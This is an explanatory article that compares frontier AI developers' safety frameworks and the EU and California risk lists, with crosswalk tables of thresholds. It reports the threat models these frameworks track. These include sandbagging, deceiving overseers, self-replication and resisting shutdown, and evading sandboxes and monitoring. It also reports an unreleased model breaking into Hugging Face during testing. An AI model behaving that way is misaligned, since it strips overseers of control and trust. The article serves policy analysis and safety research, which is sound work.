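# Comparing AI companies' risk categories to find what nobody measures

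## What a comparison of risk categories is and what it can show

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish lists of the severe dangers they watch for in those models. Each company chooses its own categories and names them itself. A comparison of risk categories shows where companies use different names for the same danger, where one lists a danger that another leaves out, and whether anyone tests for the listed dangers.

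Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability threshold for manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had no manipulation threshold when version 3.0 took effect in February, and version 3.4, from July, still has none. Of the four thresholds in version 3.4, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers automated research, and one covers misaligned AI systems (roughly, systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

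Anthropic considers manipulation a risk and tests for it. It names harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. When Anthropic announced that framework, it gave nearly the same list of risks but left out manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an evaluation of how well the model can run an influence campaign by itself.

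The mismatch shows only that, under one of Anthropic's two frameworks, no level of manipulative skill triggers stronger safeguards by itself. Anthropic writes in that framework that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that other documents deal with other concerns.

Leaving manipulation out of a framework is not obviously a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen suddenly or irreversibly. Manipulation fits the last feature poorly. Google DeepMind points to the "lower velocity" of manipulation scenarios, and it labels its manipulation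 threshold exploratory because research on the subject is young. Two companies could agree on all the facts about manipulation and still disagree about whether it belongs in a framework.

### Capability, propensity, harm and threat model

Risk categories are hard to compare largely because companies sort different kinds of things. Suppose a political consultant uses a chatbot to influence voters in a close election, and it persuades some of them to stay home by convincing them of false claims.

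A capability is something the model can do, in this case change a stranger's mind in conversation. A propensity is something the model tends to do without being asked. The consultant did ask, so his scheme is little evidence of propensity. If a voter asked the same chatbot when the polls close and it began, unprompted, to encourage her doubts about voting at all, that would be better evidence. The harm is the damage in the world, which here means citizens who don't vote because they believed something false, and perhaps an election with the wrong winner. A threat model is the whole path from the model to the harm, including who acts and how. Here, a consultant with a budget and a list of voters uses a persuasive chatbot to lower turnout in a few districts.

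Companies have classified manipulation as a capability, a propensity, a harm and a threat model. OpenAI's list included "persuasion", a capability, when the research organisation METR surveyed the industry's frameworks in March 2025 (the full table is in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Anthropic's policy mentions manipulation as a propensity. Under the threshold for misaligned systems, it recommends that developers gather evidence that their models lack the tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. The Claude system card has a section on election integrity, which is a harm, and another on malicious influence campaigns run by AI agents, which comes close to a threat model. A reader who searched these documents for the word "manipulation" would miss at least one of these entries and might misinterpret another.

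The distinction between capability and propensity also affects test design. Google DeepMind (2026) measures the two separately in trials with people, calling them "efficacy" and "propensity". The researchers first record each participant's attitude on a topic, then randomly assign participants to no AI, an AI under "explicit steering", or an AI under "non-explicit steering". Afterwards they measure attitudes again, look for changes in behaviour, survey the participants and debrief them. A model could persuade well when instructed to but rarely attempt it otherwise, or the reverse. These cases would need different safeguards, because filters against malicious customers do not stop a model from manipulating honest ones.

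Threat models matter most for the comparison because the thresholds come from them. Google DeepMind says it first analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for them. The short label in a framework therefore stands for a longer account of actors and events, and a comparison has to examine those accounts.

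### Frameworks, system cards and evaluation suites

Three kinds of document supply the material.

A safety framework is a company's policy on severe risks, written before the company knows what its next model can do. Much of it sets out which safeguards apply if a model reaches a given level. It covers few risks by design. Google DeepMind states that its other practices address risks outside the framework's scope, and Anthropic addresses such risks through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Frameworks are therefore good evidence of which risks a company has promised to treat as emergencies, but a poor guide to the full range of risks it examines.

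A company writes a system card for a particular model to publish test results, known limitations and its judgement of the risks. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 2026, runs to more than two hundred pages and covers many subjects that the thresholds don't, including child safety, political bias and the welfare of the model itself. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and used outside testers, including METR, for some. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required risk reports every three to six months, rather than with each release. In these, the company argues from capabilities, threat models and safeguards to an overall level of risk. For a comparison, both risk reports and system cards are sources of evidence.

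An evaluation suite is a set of tests. Companies, academics, government institutes and specialist firms all build suites. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a scoring rule that anyone can run again on another model. Others are trials with human participants or attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, and these are harder to repeat. A suite shows what somebody has measured, whether or not any company lists the risk.

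The three do not match exactly even within one company. In its elections work, Anthropic has tested its models against influence operations, using simulated conversations that follow step by step the tactics a bad actor might use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94 per cent. None of the four thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy requires this test, so someone who looked only for evaluations tied to that policy would miss the result.

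### How the frameworks came about

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI followed within months with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's first version dates from 17 May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve had done so by 2025, including large firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA and smaller ones such as Magic and Cohere. The count depends on how a framework is defined, and METR leaves out similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

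Publication is no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets duties for the companies that sign it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the code names four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic, including harmful manipulation. This probably explains why Anthropic puts manipulation in its compliance framework, which it uses to meet both the California law and the European code, while keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy for its own priorities.

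Companies also revise their lists, so an entry in a comparison means little without the version and date of the document behind it. In METR's table of March 2025, OpenAI covered persuasion and Google DeepMind had no entry for manipulation. By the December edition, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in its second version, and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation in the version it released that September. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them in that year.

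### What a crosswalk is

A crosswalk is a table that links each category in one scheme to the categories in another and states how they are related. The established model in AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations managing AI risks. Many of those organisations already follow another standard and need to know how it fits with the framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* is a public list of tables that show this, some from NIST and many from outside. Microsoft supplied one linking the framework to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and government bodies in Singapore and Japan supplied others linking it to their own national guidance. Japan's came in two parts, the first covering terminology in April 2024 and the second covering concepts five months later.

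To be listed by NIST, a crosswalk must link the framework to a resource that is free to use online, reflect the framework's contents accurately, and not advertise anything. NIST staff check each submission against these conditions but do not endorse the linked resource, and NIST warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. The same warning applies to comparisons of company risk lists, where a filled cell in a comparison table can be mistaken for proof of full coverage.

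For the opening example, the small crosswalk below compares Google DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation, which concerns people who misuse a model, with any counterparts at Anthropic.

| Anthropic's document and category | Relation to Google DeepMind's "harmful manipulation" |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4: misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Partial overlap. Manipulation of users comes up here, but the model is the one acting, with no human misuser |
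| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4: the other three thresholds | No counterpart |
| Frontier Compliance Framework: harmful manipulation | Same name. Whether the threat models agree depends on the two definitions |
| System card, September 2026: election integrity | Overlap in one kind of harm, with no threshold attached |

The right-hand column is the most useful part of the table. The first row is neither a match nor a gap, but if each cell held only a yes or no, we would have to record it as one or the other.

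### Listed, tested, and tested well

Three questions apply to each risk in such a table, and answering one does not answer the others: is the risk listed, is it tested, and is the test any good?

Manipulation at Anthropic shows how far they can diverge. The risk is missing from one framework and present in the other. It is tested, since the company ran its influence-campaign evaluation on a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and that version scored within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Taken alone, this looks like a model reaching a danger level. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, for two reasons. The evaluation appears saturated, which means that models now score so near the top that it can no longer tell a capable one from a more capable one. It also measures success against simulated people, who may be easier or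 harder to sway than real ones. So there is a listed risk, a published test and a score, and still no usable answer about whether the model can manipulate people at a dangerous level. (The 94 per cent from the election tests doesn't help. It tells us how often a model handled such conversations properly, and nothing about how persuasive it would be if it went along.)

Google DeepMind added its threshold in September 2025. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports that a representative, asked then what the company was doing about the danger, said it had developed a new suite of evaluations. Outsiders could not yet judge those evaluations. In March 2026, the company published an account of its trials with people, which gave readers a design to examine.

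### Risks that are on nobody's list

A crosswalk of companies' risk categories cannot show a risk that none of the companies lists, because its rows come from their lists. Adding more companies is less useful because they did not compile their lists independently. Google DeepMind, for instance, cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum as part of the discussion that informed its framework. If twelve companies leave out the same danger, each may have separately judged it minor, or one may have overlooked it early on and the rest followed its list.

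Finding such a danger takes other methods. The European code calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model to look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a known problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who study how people use models after release or consult experts from fields outside the current categories. Once someone has described a new risk, the crosswalk can include a row for it.

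## Listing the risks in each company's safety framework

A usable list records the same few facts about every risk category, in enough detail for someone else to check them. Copying only the headings from each framework produces a bad list, because two companies can use "cyber" as the heading for quite different thresholds, and a company can keep a heading while rewriting everything under it.

### How to extract a category

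The first step is to record the framework's version and date in the row itself, because people copy rows out of tables without the captions. The next is to check the company's own page for a later version.

The next step is to give each threshold its own row, since one row for a whole category can combine risk levels that a company treats differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model can reach High by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI may release a model at High once safeguards are in place, but at Critical it must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

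Splitting a row further is rarely worth the trouble. Many thresholds contain alternatives joined by "or", and these can share a row because meeting either one has the same consequences. The row should still list both, since a company can reach the threshold by one route while its critics are watching the other.

Each row then needs five facts: who acts, what the model can do, what harm follows, how severe the harm is, and what the company does when a model reaches the threshold. For OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry, the actor is a "novice" with basic relevant training. The model gives that person meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and the harm is more frequent terror attacks. OpenAI responds with tighter security and safeguards against misuse before release. The row also needs the baseline against which the company measures the model's help.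 OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

Readers usually have to look up severity elsewhere in the document. OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic, also in a footnote, describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google DeepMind uses two grades, "significant" and "severe", but doesn't put a number on either. "Severe" in a Google DeepMind row therefore depends on the company's judgement, without a stated minimum like OpenAI's.

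Where a company doesn't specify something, the entry should be "not stated". For example, Google DeepMind doesn't name an attacker in its cyber threshold. Filling in "criminals and hostile states" would probably be right, but it would attribute the extractor's threat model to Google DeepMind.

The table below applies these rules to the three oldest frameworks: Anthropic's policy 3.4 (8 July 2026), OpenAI's framework 2 (15 April 2025) and Google DeepMind's framework 3.1 (17 April 2026). "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for its current set of protections. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's security levels follow the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model.

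| Company and threshold | Who acts | What the model can do | Harm and severity | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training | Significantly helps them make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Stands in for one of a few hundred leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The same protections over more uses; advice to policymakers |
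| Anthropic: misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | The AI system | Acts with moderate autonomy and subterfuge, with wide access to sensitive assets | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Risk reports on capabilities, propensities and monitoring |
| Anthropic: automated R&D in key domains | Users, insiders or the AI system | Replaces all the company's researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace | Threats to international security; upset balance of power | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, external review |
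| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | A novice | Helps create known threats | More frequent terror attacks | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model with laboratory equipment | Enables a novel agent, or completes the whole production cycle alone | Possibly millions of deaths | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
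| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Not stated | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Many more attacks of existing kinds | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse and misalignment |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | "Unilateral actors", or the model given a broad goal | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or devises and runs novel attacks | Catastrophe through military, industrial or OpenAI systems | Halt, as above |
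| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | Equals a mid-career engineer assisting each of them | An early sign of acceleration | High-standard security |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | The AI system | Does superhuman research, or a generation's progress takes a fifth of its 2024 time | New risks outrun oversight | Halt, as above |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Helps in reference scenarios | Significant, not severe | Assessment of remaining risk before release |
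| Google DeepMind: CBRN, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Helps in reference scenarios | Severe | Security level 2+; safety case |
| Google DeepMind: cyber, critical level | Not stated | Helps with high-impact attacks | Severe | Security level 2+; safety case |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation, critical level (exploratory) | Not stated | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Severe | Security level 2+; safety case |
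| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness, tracked level | The model | Understands its own deployment and evades basic oversight | Significant loss of human control | Periodic assessment, including internal use |
| Google DeepMind: machine learning R&D, acceleration | Not stated | Has sped AI progress well beyond historical rates | Severe | Security level 3; safety case |
| Google DeepMind: machine learning R&D, automation | Not stated | Automates any Google team that works on AI capabilities | Severe, possibly catastrophic | Security level 4; safety case |

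Google DeepMind has seven rows here, OpenAI six and Anthropic four. Row counts depend on how finely a company grades its thresholds. For example, OpenAI's six rows cover three subjects at two levels each. The counts are therefore weak evidence of which company worries more, and I would distrust any ranking based on them.

### Anthropic

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its safety framework as current on 2 December 2026. Like version 3.0 from February, it has four thresholds. Three of them have kept their headings, but the contents of the thresholds have changed more than these similarities suggest.

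In Anthropic's February text, the threshold for novel weapons concerned "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, version 3.3 lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19. It also changed the team to a well-resourced one, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The required ability became more specific, as the model must now stand in for a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether a given model would reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

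The third threshold kept its definition word for word, but its heading changed from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in February to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses the subject as "Autonomy threat model 1". An extractor who worked from headings would count a deletion and an addition here, and would miss the real change in the row above.

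Anthropic has had the most trouble with automated research. Version 3.0 of its framework set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

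Version 3.4 has two routes to the threshold. On the first, models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline means both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them, over at least three model generations.
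- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate contains two such years of progress, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic also clarified in July that it does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level.

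The words "or expect" mattered on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expects to build and on how fast its work is advancing as a whole, not on anything it had seen in its existing models. In the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. Anyone filling in the row has to note that a company can cross this threshold before any single model does.

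METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The last column of the table also omits a change in Anthropic's commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The table records only Anthropic's own plans, because listing the recommendations as commitments would overstate what it has promised. The policy still includes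 a pause, but under narrower conditions. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead with a model past the automated research threshold and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI

OpenAI sorts capabilities into two groups. Tracked Categories have thresholds and required safeguards, and a capability has to meet five criteria to become one. Research Categories are areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. There are five:

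- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently on a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in code
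- nuclear and radiological threats

None of these has a threshold, so none has a row in the table. They still belong in the extraction because some have consequences, and the simplest place for them is a second list headed "named, no threshold". For long-range autonomy, OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. For sandbagging, it is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate. Two of them, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover propensity as well as ability, whereas OpenAI's tracked categories don't cover propensity.

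The April 2025 version is old for this field, and OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would replace it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two events prompted the announcement. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No third version appears to have come out by early December.

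On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and linked to the old 2025 version of the framework as the standard. That version calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't say what they would be. The September post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The row for this threshold therefore needs to cite both documents, the framework for the definition and the post for the response.

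### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. Its critical capability levels mark a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for a risk of significant harm that falls short of severe. There are two tracked capability levels so far, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness.

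OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "tracked" differently. OpenAI uses it for its most serious group of categories, while Google DeepMind uses it for the less serious tier of its levels. Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk at a tracked level, but its framework doesn't require a safety case.

A third term, "alert threshold", can cause similar confusion. Google DeepMind sets these thresholds slightly before its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Passing an alert threshold is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has reached the critical level, and the table has no rows for alert thresholds.

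Version 3.1 also combined misalignment, previously a separate exploratory category, with machine learning research in a single category. The tracked level concerns a model that understands its situation and can get around basic oversight, to the point where Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The critical levels concern the speed and automation of AI research, so a model might reach one of them without reaching the tracked level, or the reverse.

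One of those research thresholds, the acceleration level, depends on what a model has already done. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result. Google DeepMind can check this against its own records as well as through tests. It justifies this approach by saying that it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It doesn't assume this for weapons and cyberattacks, where others may work harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company does in its tests.

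The "what follows" column needs a qualification for Google DeepMind's misuse categories. The company requires its deployment safeguards process only before external release, not for internal use. It may also accept weaker safeguards if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. The requirements for the same model at the same threshold could therefore differ from one year to the next.

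### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and a Chinese framework

The remaining companies published shorter lists in 2025, and the descriptions here are based on those editions. California's disclosure law has since taken effect, so later documents may well have replaced or supplemented them. Anyone who adds rows for these companies should look for a newer edition first.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could produce them, then asks whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The cybersecurity outcomes include large-scale fraud and scams, which the category's name doesn't suggest. OpenAI says this framework informed its own criteria for tracked categories, which is further evidence that the companies' lists are not independent.

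Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, tracks CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, each on a scale from low to critical. Amazon's framework, from the same month, also covers CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations, but its third category is automated AI research. NVIDIA's list is unusual because it includes persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale, as well as cyber offence and CBRN. Unlawful discrimination has no row in the table above.

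xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 has two broad headings, malicious use and loss of control. It expresses some of its limits as test scores. For loss of control, the company aims for a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will state something it does not believe when under pressure. That limit doesn't fit the five fields well. It describes a propensity, as one benchmark measures it, and leaves the path from a dishonest answer to a loss of control for the reader to supply.

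In China, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risk levels a developer should not accept. It covers misuse risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and treats loss of control separately.

### Categories that moved

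Version histories show where a risk went after it left a list, which a table of current thresholds cannot.

The best-known case is persuasion, which OpenAI tracked from 2023 and dropped in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through restrictions on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, published on the forum LessWrong, objected that persuasion had not even become a research category. It granted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not accept that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. It also complained that comparable frameworks at other companies lacked the category. Google DeepMind later added harmful manipulation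 to its framework, in September 2025.

OpenAI's framework still partly covers persuasion. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information. OpenAI also names harmful manipulation in a separate document on its legal obligations. Listing persuasion only as "removed" would omit this coverage. A better entry gives the date the threshold ended and lists where OpenAI now deals with the risk.

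Anthropic and OpenAI both downgraded autonomous replication between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation, but no automatic upgrade in safeguards. It said the abilities it had first described, at the levels it had considered, did not warrant the next set of protections. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer includes replication among its thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI split its tracked category Model Autonomy. It continued to track self-improvement but made autonomous replication and long-range autonomy research categories, saying their threat models were not mature enough. Of the two companies' reasons, only Anthropic's is a judgement about how much protection these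 abilities require.

Anthropic moved misalignment in the opposite direction when it gave the risk its own threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Before then, the requirement to address misalignment was attached to another threshold. Once a model crossed a certain level of automated research, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Someone who recorded only the names of thresholds in 2025 would have found no misalignment category at Anthropic, although the policy already required work on it.

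Anthropic's removal of nuclear and radiological weapons is easier to overlook, because its 2025 thresholds covered them under the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Its 2026 thresholds refer only to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, noting that classified information complicates the work. Google DeepMind still covers all four.

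### Common extraction errors

Old versions of the frameworks stay online, and search engines do not always list the newest first. Anthropic helpfully keeps every edition of its policy on one page, but a reader who follows a link to one edition's PDF will not see there that a newer one exists. An archived copy of OpenAI's beta framework is still online. News coverage can also mislead. Constantin reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023, which might lead a reader to use the beta, with its persuasion category, instead of the April 2025 version now in force.

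Reading the headings without their definitions causes subtler mistakes. Part of the harm described under OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is loss of control. A model with enough cyber skill and autonomy could get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, and the company could then no longer keep track of any other risk. This is why OpenAI calls for safeguards against misalignment in this row. According to a footnote, OpenAI also gives priority to biological evaluations and uses them to indicate the level for the whole "Biological and Chemical" category, although the heading suggests that it measures both.

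The examples in a company's framework are easy to mistake for the scope of its assessments, so each row should list the stated scope separately from the part the company currently evaluates. Anthropic's threshold for automated research gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of fields where rapid progress could be dangerous, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. Listing all four as assessed would overstate the policy's reach, but the row should still show that Anthropic regards the other three as dangerous too.

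Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers any AI system that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems inside major AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained, and mentions governments as a later setting. The label "sabotage of AI research" would therefore be too narrow. It would make an AI system that sabotaged a government agency seem to fall outside the policy, and the crosswalk would wrongly show a gap there.

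## Comparing company policies with the lists that laws require

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two lists of severe risks. One is the company's voluntary policy, and the other is a document it wrote to satisfy regulators in California and the European Union. Comparing a company with itself removes one source of confusion, because differences between its two lists probably owe more to the law than to a different view of the technology. (Time matters too, as OpenAI's two documents are thirteen months apart.)

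### The four risks in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. According to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark study for the German public sector, the signatories include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta declined, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Anthropic has said it intends to sign.

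That chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for example by making weapons easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
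- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model that improves AI systems by itself.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A company first lists possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The code gives examples, including privacy, discrimination, public mental health, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The company must also consider outside research, past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

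It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The sources include a model's capabilities and propensities, and circumstances such as the tools it can use and how many people use it.

For every risk it identifies, whether from the list of four or from its own search, the company must write scenarios, run evaluations and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. For each of the four listed risks, it must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For a risk the company found itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

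### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 has no open-ended search of this kind. It defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the way a model contributes to it. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

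- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An earlier version of the bill had a different size requirement of more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

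As worded, California's cyberattack category is much narrower than Europe's. If a criminal gang used a model to plan and run a billion-dollar attack, directing the model at every stage, the European code would cover it because the model made the attack easier. On a plain reading, SB 53's cyber clause would not, because people supervised the model.

SB 53 barely covers manipulation. A model that, without supervision, swindled people out of more than $1 billion could fall under the law, which counts theft by false pretence. An influence campaign that swung an election would not fall under it by itself, however large the political damage.

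The two laws also cover different models. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework. European law could therefore require a company to assess a model that California's law doesn't cover.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting both sets of rules. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework sorts capabilities into three tiers, whereas the Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical.

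| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in similar words | A lower tier added |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3 of the CBRN category | Broader heading, similar thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category, no threshold | Within the CBRN category, but not described in any tier | Listed as a systemic risk, still no threshold |
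| Harmful manipulation | No category | A category with no tiers described | Added |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Part of loss of control | Merged and redefined |
| Sandbagging, undermining safeguards, replication, long-range autonomy | Research categories, no thresholds | Partly covered by the loss-of-control tiers | Some now have exploratory tiers |
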